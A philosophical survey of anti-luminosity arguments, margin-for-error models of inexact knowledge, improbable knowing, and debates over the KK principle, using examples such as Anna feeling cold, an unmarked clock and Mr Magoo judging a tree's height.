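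A more promising response is to question the account of belief. Srinivasan relies on the common view that believing something is just having enough confidence in it. On another view, believing something is treating the question as closed. Mirra might then lean strongly towards thinking that the far row is real, yet leave the question open and walk over to check before she acts. Her attitudes to the two rows would then really differ. But Williamson's degrees of confidence measure how far someone relies on a premise, and someone who checks first is not relying on it. In his sense, Mirra's confidence would be high for the real barns and much lower for the fakes. This response therefore needs an abrupt change in confidence at the boundary.

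### What an abrupt drop would have to do

Srinivasan accepts that such a change would make luminosity possible. If Henrietta's confidence that the glass was at least half empty jumped from 0 to 80 per cent exactly when it became half empty, she would safely believe this whenever it was true, and the condition would be luminous for her. Likewise, feeling cold could be luminous for Anna if her confidence that she felt cold dropped suddenly when the feeling ended. It would not have to drop from complete certainty to zero, and it could fall gradually before and after the drop.

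For feeling cold to be luminous without violating confidence-safety, Anna must meet two conditions:

- In every case in which she feels cold and has done what she can to settle the question, she is confident enough to know it.
- If she feels cold in one case and not in another that is sufficiently similar, her confidence in the other case is *more* than slightly lower.

If "slightly" means by up to 0.01, a drop from 0.8 to 0.7 meets the second condition. But Anna would still rely on a false premise in about seven decisions out of ten, which is what seemed wrong with Henrietta. Anyone persuaded by the Henrietta example should want a much larger drop, such as from 0.8 to 0.

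The drop must also occur in the right place, on other possible mornings as well as the actual one. Berker says it would be a lucky accident if Anna's confidence about the air temperature dropped at exactly the right moment, as he said about her belief.

Suppose that her confidence that she *feels* cold also drops at the right moment only by luck. On the actual morning, it stays at 0.8 until she passes below 0 units, then drops to 0. On a very similar possible morning, it does not drop until she passes below −0.2 units, perhaps because she slept slightly worse. At −0.1 units on that morning, she does not feel cold, but her confidence is still 0.8. This case is very similar to the actual case at 0.1 units, in which she feels cold and is equally confident. Confidence-safety therefore implies that, at 0.1 units on the actual morning, she does not know that she feels cold, even though her confidence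 later drops at the right point.

Luminosity would still fail if the drop could only come early. Suppose that on another possible morning Anna's confidence drops at 0.2 units. Between 0.2 and 0 units she still feels cold but no longer believes it, so she does not know it. Luminosity covers merely possible cases too, so this is a counterexample even if it never happens. For luminosity to hold, the drop must always occur exactly where the feeling ends, though its size can vary from one morning to another. If its position varied by even a thousandth of a unit, the same problem would arise on a smaller scale.

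People do change their minds suddenly. Someone who has had a headache all afternoon may suddenly realise that it has gone, but typically it went some time earlier. De Rizzo defends abrupt changes in a person's confidence about what she believes, but finds it utterly implausible that a person's confidence that she feels cold drops from 1 to 0 when the sensation falls below some threshold.

A defender of luminosity therefore needs to explain why the drop must coincide with the end of the feeling. Berker suggests that how cold someone feels might be constitutively connected to how confident she is that she feels cold, at least when she has fully considered the matter. But the connection would have to be very exact. It would also have to make Williamson's story impossible, since Anna's confidence in it falls gradually while she attends to her feelings as closely as she can. Srinivasan makes an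 empirical claim about dispositions, which she extends from belief to confidence, and Anna would have to be an exception to it precisely at the boundary.

Goldstein and Waxman doubt that luminosity holds even for an ideally reliable person, who in nearby cases relies on the premise that she feels cold exactly when she does feel cold. Suppose that the nearby cases are those within 5 units of the actual one, all equally likely. At 0 units, the threshold for feeling cold, she feels cold in only about half of these cases, so her confidence, as they define it, is about 0.5. It rises to 0.8 at 3 units and 1 at 5 units. Her confidence changes smoothly even though her reliance stops abruptly. If knowledge requires a confidence of at least 0.8, then from 0 up to 3 units she feels cold without knowing it.

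This argument assumes that knowledge requires high confidence, which Goldstein and Waxman regard as a version of the familiar idea that knowledge requires belief. It does not use confidence-safety, which they reject because whether an ideally reliable person satisfies it depends on where the thresholds for belief, coldness and similarity happen to lie.

Given their definition of confidence, this assumption is hard to accept. At 1 unit the ideally reliable person feels cold and relies on the premise that she does, and she does not rely on it falsely in any nearby case. Her confidence is low only because in many nearby cases she does not feel cold and rightly does not rely on the premise that she does. It is odd to say that this prevents her from knowing that she feels cold now. Berker similarly argued that knowing something does not require believing it in every similar case.

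## Models in which knowledge has a fixed margin

Williamson works out what follows from a margin for error by studying a simplified subject, ignoring almost everything about the subject except the margin. He uses possible-worlds models, the standard tool of epistemic logic since Hintikka.

A *world* in such a model is one way things might be, in the respects that matter. If a coin lies under one of three cups, there are three worlds, one for each cup. A *proposition* is the set of worlds in which it is true, so the proposition that the coin is not under the left cup contains the other two worlds. To represent what a subject knows, we say that a world x is *accessible* from a world w if everything she knows in w is true in x. In other words, for all she knows in w, she might be in x. The rule for knowledge is then:

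A subject knows p in w if and only if p is true in every world accessible from w.

Suppose the coin is under the middle cup and she has looked only under the left one. The middle and right worlds are accessible, so she knows that the coin is not under the left cup but doesn't know that it is under the middle one.

The rule makes her *logically omniscient*, meaning that she knows everything that follows from what she knows. No real person is like this, but Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, treats it as a harmless idealisation because "bad logic cannot compensate for bad eyesight". If a perfect reasoner cannot tell where she is, people who reason imperfectly will do no better.

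### The clock

In Williamson's main example, you look from a distance at a plain dial with no marks and a single hand. Dutant and Rosenkranz (2019), in *Inexact knowledge 2.0*, give the hand sixty possible positions, which we can number from 0 to 59. Worlds differ only in where the hand is, so each position is a world. In the *fixed-margin model*, you know exactly what holds at every position within a set distance m of the actual one:

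x is accessible from w if and only if x is at most m steps from w.

Suppose the hand is at 20 and m is 2. You cannot rule out 18, 19, 20, 21 or 22, so the strongest thing you know is that the hand is between 18 and 22. (All ranges here include their endpoints.) The example stays close to 20, so we can treat the positions as points on a line. Williamson uses a circle because a line has ends, where fewer points lie within the margin.

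In a trivial sense, you know exactly where the hand is, since you can look at it and think "it is *there*". The model leaves out such knowledge, and therefore also Duncan's "I feel *this*". Dutant and Rosenkranz suggest a test for the kind of knowledge it does cover. You hold a second, marked dial and cross out every position where you think the distant hand is not. In the example, you would leave five marks uncrossed.

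Accessibility in this model is *reflexive*, because every position is within 2 steps of itself. It is *symmetric*, because the distance between two positions is the same in both directions. But it is not *transitive*, because 22 is accessible from 20 and 24 is accessible from 22, but 24 is 4 steps from 20.

Now let p be the proposition that the hand is between 15 and 25. You know p at a position only if p is true everywhere within 2 steps of it, so you know p from 17 to 23. You know that you know p only if you would know p everywhere within 2 steps, which leaves 19 to 21. Each further level removes two positions from both ends:

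| Claim | Where it is true | True at 20? |
|---|---|---|
| p | 15 to 25 | Yes |
| You know p | 17 to 23 | Yes |
| You know that you know p | 19 to 21 | Yes |
| You know that you know that you know p | Nowhere | No |

At 20 you therefore know p and know that you know it, but you do not know that you know that you know it. So the KK principle fails in the model.

### Which conditions can be luminous

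A condition is luminous in the model if, at every position where it holds, you know that it holds. The condition that the hand is between 15 and 25 is not luminous, because at 15, 16, 24 and 25 it holds but you do not know that it does. Knowing that you know p is not luminous either, since it holds from 19 to 21 but you never know that it does.

These are instances of a general result. If one can get from any point to any other by steps no longer than m, then a luminous condition obtains either everywhere or nowhere. The proof follows the argument about Anna:

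1. Suppose that a luminous condition C obtains at some point w.
2. Because C is luminous, you know at w that it obtains. So C obtains at every point within m of w.
3. You know that C obtains at each of those points too, so it also obtains at every point within m of any of them.
4. Repeating this eventually takes us to every point, so C obtains everywhere.

If a luminous condition C obtains at 20 on the clock, it obtains from 18 to 22 after one round of the argument, from 16 to 24 after two, and on the whole dial after fifteen, so the only luminous conditions are those that obtain everywhere on the dial or nowhere.

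The assumption about steps corresponds to gradual change. If the hand could stop only at 0, 10, 20 and so on, you would always know where it was, because no other possible position would lie within the margin. Every condition about the hand would then be luminous.

We can apply the model to Anna by letting the points be strengths of her feeling of cold. But this does not refute the claim that feeling cold is luminous, because the definition of accessibility already gives her a margin for error about her feelings. Someone who thinks feelings are tied to beliefs about them will deny that the model describes her.

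Bonnay and Égré, in *Vagueness and Introspection*, keep the margin but change the rule for knowledge about knowledge. Under their "centered" rule, whether you know at 23 that you know p depends only on the positions within 2 steps of 23, not on the positions within 2 steps of those. You then know that you know p wherever you know p, so knowing p is luminous, though not trivial. But p itself is true at 24 without your knowing it, so the anti-luminosity result still holds for conditions about the hand. Oddly, at 23 you know that you know p even though you cannot rule out that the hand is at 24, where you would not know p.

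### Improbable knowing

Williamson then adds probabilities to the model. Before you look, all sixty positions are equally likely. Your evidence is what you know after looking, so the probability of a claim on your evidence is the proportion of accessible positions at which it is true.

With the hand at 20, you know that it is somewhere from 18 to 22. Call this proposition S. If the hand were at 19, you could not rule out 17, so you would not know S. You would not know it at any other position either. Since 20 is only one of the five positions you cannot rule out, the probability on your evidence that you know S is 1/5, even though you do know it.

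In general, if the margin is m steps, the probability on your evidence that you know is 1/(2m + 1). If we divide the dial into 6,000 positions and your eyesight stays the same, the margin becomes 200 steps and the probability falls to 1/401. Williamson calls this *improbable knowing* and describes it as an extreme case of anti-luminosity. Luminosity fails whenever you are in a state and your evidence doesn't make it certain that you are, but here your evidence makes it almost certain that you are not.

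For much of what you know, the probability that you know it is higher than 1/5. You would know p at each of the five accessible positions, so the probability that you know p is 1. The probability that you know that you know p is 3/5. The probability that you know S is only 1/5 because S is the strongest thing you know about the hand and is true only at those five positions.

The result is hard to avoid by changing the model's assumptions. A stricter standard for knowledge widens the margin, which lowers the probability further unless the margin becomes so wide that you learn nothing by looking. Separating evidence from knowledge does not help either. If your evidence had its own margin of 3 steps, you would still know S only at 20, but seven positions would be compatible with your evidence, so the probability that you know S would be 1/7. You can even know how improbable your knowledge is,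 because the probability that you know S is at most 1/5 wherever the hand is. You therefore know that this limit holds, know that you know it, and so on without end.

Williamson also proves that when you know something, the probability that you know it can be any fraction strictly between 0 and 1. His proof starts with three worlds, x, y and z. Each is accessible from itself and from its neighbours, but x and z are not accessible from each other. You know that you are not in z when you are in x, but not when you are in y. We then replace each of x and y with one or more indistinguishable copies. With one copy of x and 99 of y, the probability in x that you know that you are not in z is 1/100. Changing the numbers of copies yields any other fraction.

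In these models, a person can know many separate things even when the probability that she knows them all is very low. Suppose that a historian has carefully checked 500 unrelated facts. Give each fact its own scale from 0 to 198, on which the fact is true at every point above 0, and let the historian's margin be 99. If each fact is actually at 198, she knows all 500, and because she is logically omniscient, she also knows their conjunction. But she cannot rule out any point from 99 to 198 on a given scale, and she would know the fact at all but one of these 100 points. So for each fact, the probability that she knows it is 99 per cent, and the probability that she knows all 500 is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent.

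Williamson suggests that this is why people tend to say that such a historian knows each fact but not the long statement. They notice that, on her evidence, she probably does not know it, and conclude that she does not. This explains only part of the tendency. In the model the long statement has probability 1, whereas people who doubt that a historian knows it usually think it likely to be *false*, because even careful historians make mistakes. To answer them, Williamson has to rely on his view that whatever she knows is part of her evidence.

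### Quantities that could not easily have differed

A safety requirement supports the clock model only if the hand could easily have been somewhere else. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, objects that people also have inexact knowledge of quantities whose value is the same in every close case. For example, a hiker might judge by eye that a peak is more than 3,000 metres high when it is 3,001. Her eyesight is not good enough for her to know that it is above 3,000. But the peak could not easily have been two metres lower, so there is no close case in which her belief is false, and Williamson's argument for a margin does not apply. Mahtani rejects two possible replies and concludes that Williamson's account of inexact knowledge is not compelling.

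One can still explain the hiker's ignorance if knowledge also requires avoiding error about *similar* propositions, a requirement Berker finds in Williamson's treatment of lucky guesses. The hiker could easily have judged that the peak was more than 3,010 metres high. But then her ignorance is due to how her beliefs, rather than the height, could have varied, so it gives no reason to use a model that has different heights as its worlds.

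The objection therefore counts against the claim that all inexact knowledge has a margin for error, but it does little to support luminosity, because Anna's feeling of cold does change. Even if some people's feelings are so stable that they could not easily have differed, luminosity would have to hold for Anna too.

### Margins that vary

The margin in the clock model is the same in every world, so you know exactly how good your eyesight is. Williamson agrees that this is unrealistic. We can remove the assumption by letting each world consist of a position of the hand and a margin. If the hand is at 20 and your margin is 2, you may be unable to rule out a world in which the hand is at 21 and your margin is 1.

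In that world you would know that the hand is between 20 and 22, so you would know S. This raises the probability that you know S, but Williamson argues that it should still not be much above 1/2. You could not know S with a margin of more than 2, because you could not rule out enough positions. Suppose that your margin is smaller than 2 with probability 1/4, exactly 2 with probability 1/2, and larger with probability 1/4. Even if you were certain to know S with a smaller margin, the probability that you know it would be at most 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/5, which is 0.35.

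Varying margins can also make accessibility non-symmetric. *Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?* argues for this for a similar relation, which governs the word "definitely". On the clock, if the hand is at 20 and your margin is 3, you may be unable to rule out that it is at 23 and your margin is 2. But if it were at 23 and your margin were 2, you could rule out 20.

The proof of the anti-luminosity result requires only a chain of accessible worlds from each world to every other, not symmetry. If you are always a little unsure of both the hand's position and your margin, such chains exist and the result holds. If you always knew your margin exactly, no chain would lead from a world where it is 2 to a world where it is 3, so having a margin of 2 would be luminous without being trivial. The result would still hold for every condition that concerns only the hand, because a chain would lead round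 the dial with the margin unchanged.

In *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, Williamson shows that such chains depend little on the details of the model. Worlds may now also differ in any other way, such as in a bias that makes you better at judging positions near six and twelve o'clock. He assumes that for every world and every rotation of the dial, another world differs only by that rotation, with the bias rotated too. He also assumes that smaller rotations are no easier to detect than larger ones, and that in a realistic world you know something about the hand's position but cannot detect every rotation.

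Suppose such a world is rotated by an amount too small for you to detect. Your powers of discrimination are the same in the rotated world, apart from the rotation, so you could not detect a second rotation of the same size there. Repeated rotations can reach every position on the dial. Williamson uses this chain of worlds to argue against the KK principle, but it also extends the anti-luminosity result. If a luminous condition concerns only the hand's position and obtains in the first world, it obtains wherever the hand is.

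### Knowing what one cannot rule out

When you look at a distant clock, you can often name several positions of the hand that you know you cannot rule out. Dutant and Rosenkranz think this is obvious, but it is impossible in the fixed-margin model. Suppose again that the hand is at 20 and your margin is 2. You cannot rule out 19, but you do not know that you cannot, because for all you know the hand is at 22, and in that case you would rule out everything below 20. Only 20 is within 2 steps of every position from 18 to 22. So if you know that you cannot rule out a particular position, the hand must be there.

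This does not mean you could find the hand by reflecting on your ignorance, since you do not know that you know that you cannot rule out 20. But the model is clearly too strict about this sort of knowledge, and Dutant and Rosenkranz think this also makes it suspect as evidence against the KK principle. Making the margin uncertain would, on its own, make the problem worse, because if the hand might be at 22 and your margin might be 1, then for all you know you can rule out even 20.

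Their solution is to connect the margin with the hand's position. If the hand looks to be at about 20, it is natural to think that *if* it is really at 22, then your eyesight is not very good. In one of their models, the range of positions that you cannot rule out grows by one step in both directions for each step between the hand and 20:

| Position of the hand | Not ruled out, fixed margin | Not ruled out, widening margin |
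|---|---|---|
| 18 | 16 to 20 | 16 to 24 |
| 19 | 17 to 21 | 17 to 23 |
| 20 | 18 to 22 | 18 to 22 |
| 21 | 19 to 23 | 17 to 23 |
| 22 | 20 to 24 | 16 to 24 |

With a fixed margin, only position 20 is in every row, but with a widening margin, positions 18 to 22 all are, so you know that you cannot rule out any of them.

The result still holds for conditions about the hand. At 21, for example, S is true but you cannot rule out 17, so you do not know S. More generally, 20 is accessible from every position, and a chain leads from 20 to 22, from 22 to 24, and so on around the dial.

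This model does allow a new kind of luminosity. Dutant and Rosenkranz prove that in it, if you know that you do not know something, you know that you know this. Knowing that you cannot rule out 19 is therefore luminous. It is not trivial, because in other worlds the hand looks to be somewhere else. There is no chain from those worlds to this one, because the model assumes that you know exactly how your ignorance depends on the hand's position.

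Dutant and Rosenkranz then drop that assumption. Suppose the hand is at 30, where it looks to be, your margin there is 5, and you can tell your margin only to within one step. You then know that you cannot rule out 26, because you could not do so even with a margin of 4. But for all you know, your margin is 4. If it were 4, then for all you knew it would be 3, and with a margin of 3 you could rule out 26. So you do not know that you know that you cannot rule out 26, and the new kind of luminosity no longer holds.

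### How things appear and how they are

In the fixed-margin model, the range of positions that you cannot rule out is always centred on the hand's actual position. Baltag and van Benthem call this assumption the "Centering Fallacy" in *Some Thoughts on the Logic of Imprecise Observation*. In their example, a tree is 666 inches tall but looks 665 inches tall to an observer who knows that he can be wrong by up to 25 inches. He concludes that it is between 640 and 690 inches tall, which rules out 691 inches, although that is only 25 inches more than the actual height.

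Similarly, suppose you know that the hand never appears more than 2 steps from where it is. If it is at 22 but appears to be at 20, you know that it is between 18 and 22. You have ruled out 23, which is one step from its actual position, so the margin principle is false.

Conditions about the hand are still not luminous. If the hand had been at 22 and had appeared there, you would have known only that it was between 20 and 24, so you would not have known that it was between 18 and 22, even though it was. The chain also returns, because the same position can produce different appearances and each appearance is compatible with several positions.

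Baltag and van Benthem stress that repeated observations can make knowledge more precise. If you look again and the hand appears to be at 23, you can combine the two observations and conclude that it is at 21 or 22. Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, similarly holds that margin principles describe what a person learns from one inexact observation, not everything the person knows. This point matters less for Anna than for someone watching a stationary hand, because her feeling has changed by the time she attends to it again.

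In Williamson's own model of appearance and reality, the hand can appear any distance from where it is, and the larger the error, the less you know. Dutant and Rosenkranz point out that this model has the same structure as their model with a margin that widens in both directions, though they reach theirs without mentioning appearances. Improbable knowing still occurs in Williamson's model. When the hand is at 20 and appears to be there, the probability that you know S is again 1/5.

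In all these models of appearance, you know exactly how things appear to you. The condition that the hand appears to be at 20 is therefore luminous, and it is not trivial. This is consistent with the general result, since no chain leads from a world with one appearance to a world with another. Williamson calls the assumption of exact knowledge a concession to an old-fashioned view of knowledge and does not accept it. He finds it at least as hard to introspect the time on his "phenomenal clock" as to see the time on a real one. If you cannot always distinguish slightly different appearances, there are chains between them too, and conditions about appearances are no more luminous than conditions about the hand.

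The models cannot settle whether people know exactly how things appear to them, because the modeller has to decide this first. *Margins and Errors* notes that the reading on a digital scale is easy to separate from what we do with it, but that this separation is much harder when we judge something by eye. In Anna's case, it is not even clear which part of the model represents her feeling. If the hand represents it, her judgements about it are inexact and feeling cold is not luminous. Defenders of a constitutive connection will say that the appearance represents it, and that she knows the appearance exactly.

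## Whether one can know that one knows

The KK principle fails in the fixed-margin model, but its defenders can attribute the failure to the model. Williamson also argues directly against the principle, using the example of a man with poor eyesight who reasons about what he sees. Dutant's *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection* sets out the argument's assumptions one by one.

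### Mr Magoo and the tree

Mr Magoo looks at a distant tree and wonders how tall it is. He can see that it is not 10 inches tall and not 1,000 inches tall, but his estimates can be wrong by an inch either way. So if he knows that the tree is not a certain height, it is not an inch taller or shorter than that height either. In fact the tree is 100 inches tall. The argument makes five further assumptions:

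- *Sight*: Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
- *Known margin*: for every height i, Magoo knows that if he knows that the tree is not i inches tall, then it is not i + 1 inches tall.
- *Deduction*: Magoo knows whatever he deduces from what he knows.
- *KK*: if Magoo knows something, he knows that he knows it.
- *Truth*: Magoo knows only what is true.

Let K stand for "Magoo knows that" and pᵢ for "the tree is i inches tall". The first round goes like this:

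1. K¬p₀ (Sight)
2. KK¬p₀ (from 1, by KK)
3. K(K¬p₀ → ¬p₁) (Known margin)
4. K¬p₁ (from 2 and 3, by Deduction)

Magoo now knows that the tree is not 1 inch tall. Repeating the same steps shows that he knows it is not 2 inches tall, then not 3. After a hundred rounds, he knows that the tree is not 100 inches tall. But the tree is 100 inches tall, so this contradicts Truth.

Williamson keeps the other assumptions and rejects KK. In a model with a fixed margin of one inch, the reasoning fails at 98. Magoo knows that the tree is not 98 inches tall, but for all he knows it is 99, and if it were 99 he could not rule out 98. He therefore does not know that he knows the tree is not 98 inches tall.

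Dutant points out that Magoo need only know that his margin is at least a tenth of an inch, not its precise size. This makes the argument longer but no weaker. The argument would also work just as well if we gave "knows" a sharp boundary, so it does not depend on the word's vagueness.

The argument about Anna had no counterpart to Known margin. It required her to have a margin for error, but not to know about it or reason from it. Magoo uses his margin as a premise in his own reasoning, so a critic can grant that he has one and still deny that he knows he has it, or that he may use the premise a hundred times. In another respect, Magoo's case is harder to resist, because his margin concerns a tree, while Anna's concerned her own feelings, and many philosophers deny that people have a margin for error about those.

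Dutant describes a drawback of rejecting KK. If Williamson is right, no possible subject, however idealised, satisfies the principle for anything they know inexactly. Magoo cannot have unlimited iterations even of his knowledge that the tree is more than a thousandth of an inch tall.

One could reject Deduction instead. Moeller (2014), in *Defeasible Knowledge*, starts from the idea that misleading evidence can destroy knowledge. Suzy sees a red object in normal light and knows that it is red. A friend she trusts then tells her, falsely, that the lighting would make anything look red. Even if Suzy still believes that the object is red, she no longer seems to know it. Moeller argues that the deduction principle Williamson prefers conflicts with such losses of knowledge, so the absurd result is a reason to doubt that principle rather than KK. However, nobody misleads Magoo, so a critic who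 rejects Deduction must say which of his deductions fails to give him knowledge, and why. Dutant adds that the argument needs only a restricted version of Deduction, which looks harmless.

### Using the margin only once

Jérôme Dokic and Paul Égré distinguish *perceptual* knowledge, which has a margin for error and does not satisfy KK, from *reflective* knowledge, which has no such margin and does satisfy KK. The distinction reflects a view Égré defends in *Reliability, Margin for Error and Self-Knowledge* (2006), that knowledge is modular and our logic should represent its parts separately.

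On this view, Magoo knows by reflection that if he *sees* that the tree is not i inches tall, then it is not i + 1 inches tall. He sees that it is not 0 inches tall, knows by reflection that he sees this, and concludes that it is not 1 inch tall. But he has inferred this conclusion rather than seen it, so he cannot apply the margin principle to it, and the regress stops after one step.

Michael Cohen reaches the same result without positing two kinds of knowledge. He compares Magoo to students whose teachers, Aya and Bob, are not in touch with each other. Aya writes to the class that there will be no quiz on Monday. Bob then writes that there will be a quiz that week, but that if the students know from what *Aya* told them that there is no quiz on a given day, there will be none on the next day either. The students can rule out Monday and Tuesday, but not Wednesday, because their knowledge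 about Tuesday comes partly from Bob. Similarly, Magoo can apply his margin only to what he has learned by sight, not to everything he knows.

Cohen objects that Dokic and Égré's distinction between perception and reflection cannot explain the students' case, because the students have only testimony to go on. Distinguishing two kinds of knowledge also divides KK into eight principles, and we would have to decide which of them to accept.

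*Inexact Knowledge and Dynamic Introspection* also applies the margin only to what an observation teaches, and introduces a logical operator for the act of observing. Suppose a clock shows 12:17, and an oracle tells Ann that the time is not between 12:00 and 12:16. She then knows that it is not 12:16, although the clock shows only a minute later, because she learned this from the oracle rather than by looking. The paper keeps KK, so Ann may always know what she currently knows, but it rejects the principle that if an observation would give her knowledge, she knows beforehand that it would.

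But if Magoo can use his margin of error even once, he learns more than his eyesight should allow. Suppose he sees that the tree is between 99 and 101 inches tall, and knows that he sees this. He sees that it is not 98, so by one use of the margin it is not 99. He sees that it is not 102, so by the same reasoning it is not 101. So by reasoning about the limits of his eyesight, he concludes that the tree is exactly 100 inches tall.

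Cohen anticipates a related worry, that even one use of the margin gives Magoo more knowledge than he is supposed to have. He answers that the extra knowledge is not purely perceptual. That removes the contradiction, but Magoo still ends up knowing the exact height. If he were unsure which heights his eyes had ruled out, he would not know the exact height, but he would then see that the tree was not 98 inches tall without knowing that he saw it. Williamson's opponents wanted to avoid this kind of ignorance.

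### Judging knowledge from where one is

The centred rule for knowledge about knowledge blocks the argument at Known margin. Bonnay and Égré (2006), in *A Non-Standard Semantics for Inexact Knowledge with Introspection*, illustrate it with objects that you see from a distance. Objects of up to 11 centimetres fit into a certain box and larger ones do not. You cannot distinguish sizes one centimetre apart, but you can distinguish sizes two centimetres apart. Here are the results for five sizes:

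| Size in cm | Does it fit? | Do you know that it fits? | Do you know that you know? (standard rule) | Do you know that you know? (centred rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 11 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 12 | No | No | No | No |
| 13 | No | No | No | No |

The two rules give different results when the object's size is 10. You cannot rule out 9, 10 or 11, and an object of any of these sizes fits, so you know that the object fits. On the standard rule, you do not know that you know this, because if the size were 11, you could not rule out 12, which is too big to fit. The centred rule considers only the sizes you cannot rule out when the size is 10. The object fits at all three, so you know that you know it fits, and the same holds at every higher level of knowledge.

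Positive introspection holds again, although the relation between sizes is still not transitive. Bonnay and Égré think this fits how people reflect. Knowing that you see something need not depend on the same powers of discrimination as seeing it.

The drawback is that you no longer know your own margin. Suppose the object is 11 centimetres. You know that it is not 9, but you cannot rule out 10. To know your margin, you would have to know that *if you know it is not 9, then it is not 10*. Under the centred rule, what you know depends on the actual length, 11, even when we consider the possibility that the object is 10. You therefore still count as knowing that it is not 9 in that possibility, so the conditional is false in a possibility you cannot rule out. Dutant objects that you could not even know a much weaker version of your margin, such as a tenth of its true size. It is odd if knowing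 exactly what you know prevents you from learning that your eyesight is imperfect.

Bonnay and Égré also offer a compromise that uses the standard rule for the first few levels of knowledge and the centred rule after that. You might then know something without knowing that you know it, but once you reached a certain level, all the higher ones would follow. They treat where the change occurs, if it occurs at all, as a question for psychology.

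### A margin around the estimate

Joseph Halpern gives up the margin principle. In his model, which Dutant describes, a situation consists of the tree's height and Magoo's estimate of it, and the two never differ by more than an inch. Magoo cannot rule out any height at which he might have made the same estimate.

Suppose the tree is 100 inches tall and Magoo estimates 99. He can then rule out 101 inches, even though that is very close to the true height, as in the clock models that separate appearance from reality. His estimate is still 99 in every situation he cannot rule out, so he knows the same things in all of them, and KK therefore holds.

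Dutant replaces Williamson's margin with the requirement that when Magoo's *estimate* is i + 1 inches, he cannot rule out a height of i inches. This still prevents him from knowing the exact height by sight, but it no longer supports the regress. If Magoo knows that the tree is not 99 inches tall, it follows that he did not estimate it at 100 inches, but the tree could still be 100 inches tall.

In Halpern's model, however, Magoo always knows exactly what his estimate is. Dutant finds this unrealistic, so he has Magoo also estimate his own estimates, and these second estimates may also be wrong by an inch. Suppose Magoo estimates that the tree is 100 inches tall, so he knows it is not 98. He also estimates, correctly, that his estimate is 100. But he could have made this second estimate even if his first had been 99, and then he would not have known that the tree was not 98. So he does not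 know that he knows the tree is not 98 inches tall.

KK now holds between two levels only if Magoo's information about the lower one is perfect. Dutant is drawn to the idea that KK fails at the first few levels, where people can be wrong about their own experiences, and holds higher up, where a single state of mind counts as knowledge at every further level. This would let Magoo know that the tree is not 0 inches tall, know that he knows it, and so on without end. It also shifts the dispute from the tree to Magoo's knowledge of his own mind.

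### Knowledge as information

Daniel Greco and Robert Stalnaker defend KK with a theory of knowledge as information. Williamson summarises their argument using the unmarked clock. When you look at the dial, you enter a state, S. Suppose that under normal conditions, the hand is between 18 and 22 whenever you are in S. Being in S then carries the information that the hand is in that range, and puts you in a position to know it. This connection holds in every normal situation in which you are in S, so S also carries the information that you know where the hand is, and you are in a position to know that you know.

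Williamson objects to the argument's use of normality, because what is normal can change. When women had only recently gained the vote, it was normal for women to vote, but it was not yet normal for this to be normal. The argument needs the connection between S and the hand to hold normally *in normal conditions*, and if normality does not iterate, we cannot infer this from the fact that the connection holds normally.

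His second objection again uses rotational symmetry. If a rotation of one degree left you in the same state, then by symmetry so would every further rotation of one degree. Your state would be the same wherever the hand was, and you would have learned nothing by looking. The only alternative is that every rotation, however small, puts you in a different state. On the information theory, every state carries the information that you are in it, so you would be in a position to know which of these countless states you were in, however finely they differed.

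Williamson finds this kind of self-knowledge no easier to explain than knowledge of what time the clock shows. Even if your brain contained a perfect picture of the dial, you would still have to read the time from the picture. Similarly, your total physical state carries exact information about your blood pressure, but you still have to measure it.

Nilanjan Das and Bernhard Salow focus on how people form the belief that they know. They argue that if you know something, you can base your belief that you know it on that knowledge. A belief with this basis cannot be false, they say, so it is knowledge. They treat a belief as safe if you could not easily have held it falsely on the same basis. Williamson replies that sameness of basis faces the same dilemma as sameness of state. We want to compare your belief with one formed after a rotation of one degree but not with one formed after a rotation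 of 180 degrees, but symmetry requires us to include either every rotation or none.

Williamson recommends comparing beliefs with *similar* bases. Similarity is not transitive, so a situation in which you know may be similar to one in which you do not, and the argument for KK fails. A defender of KK could accept that every small rotation gives you a different basis, but then each belief could be compared only with itself, and safety would rule out hardly any errors.

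### Between the KK principle and its denial

Another argument for KK is that it can explain why it sounds wrong to assert "it is raining, but I don't know whether I know that it is raining". If people should assert only what they know, a speaker should assert this only if they know both halves. But if KK is true, anyone who knows the first half also knows that they know it. The second half is then false, so they cannot know it.

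Goldstein replies in *Fragile Knowledge* that a weaker principle is enough. According to this principle, which he calls *Fragility*, if you know that you don't know that you know something, then you don't know it. Jean, for example, once studied English history but has forgotten the lessons. She thinks she is guessing when she gives the date of Queen Elizabeth's death, yet she reliably gets it right. Goldstein can allow that she knows the date without knowing that she knows it. But Fragility implies that she can't learn this about herself and still know the date.

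In *Iterated Knowledge* (2024), Goldstein turns this into a general position. You *omega know* something if you know it, know that you know it, and so on without end. KK implies that people omega know everything they know. *Omega scepticism*, which a fixed margin supports, says that they omega know almost nothing about the world. Goldstein rejects both views and develops three ways of going between them:

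- *Reflective Luminosity*: if you know that you know something, you omega know it.
- *Fragility*, in a stronger form: if you know something, then for all you know, you omega know it.
- *Variable Margins*: there is always some margin for error, but its size can vary.

Variable margins help because each further level of knowledge can require a smaller margin. Suppose a tree looks 100 inches tall to Magoo. If the first level of knowledge requires a margin of 5 inches, the second 2.5, and each further level half as much as the last, the total never reaches 10 inches. He can then omega know that the tree is more than 90 inches tall. With a fixed margin, the total would eventually exceed any finite range.

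Goldstein thinks omega knowledge matters because of how rules work. For example, you may drive home only if you are sober. If you have had two beers and don't know whether you are sober, you should not drive even if you are. So you must also know that you are sober and, by the same reasoning, know that you know it, and so on. If these steps are right, omega scepticism implies that almost everything people do is forbidden. One can reply that each further requirement matters less than the one before. Goldstein answers that people's assertions do not fit this pattern, since "it is raining, but I don't know that I know that I know it" still sounds bad.

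### Whether more levels are better

Salow, in *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge*, argues that extra levels of knowledge can be worth nothing. Suppose you correctly count 350 people in a lecture room, and you can know the true number only to within 5 plus the error in your count. You then know that there are at most 355 people. But you do not know that you know this, because for all you know there are 355, in which case your count would be off by 5 and you could not rule out 360.

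A trustworthy oracle now tells you that your count was not off by 1 to 5 people. From this and your count of 350, you can conclude that there are exactly 350 people. If you know well enough how your counting and the oracle work, you can then know that you know this, know that you know that you know it, and so on for as many levels as you like. The oracle's report also gives you as many levels of knowledge that there are at most 355 people.

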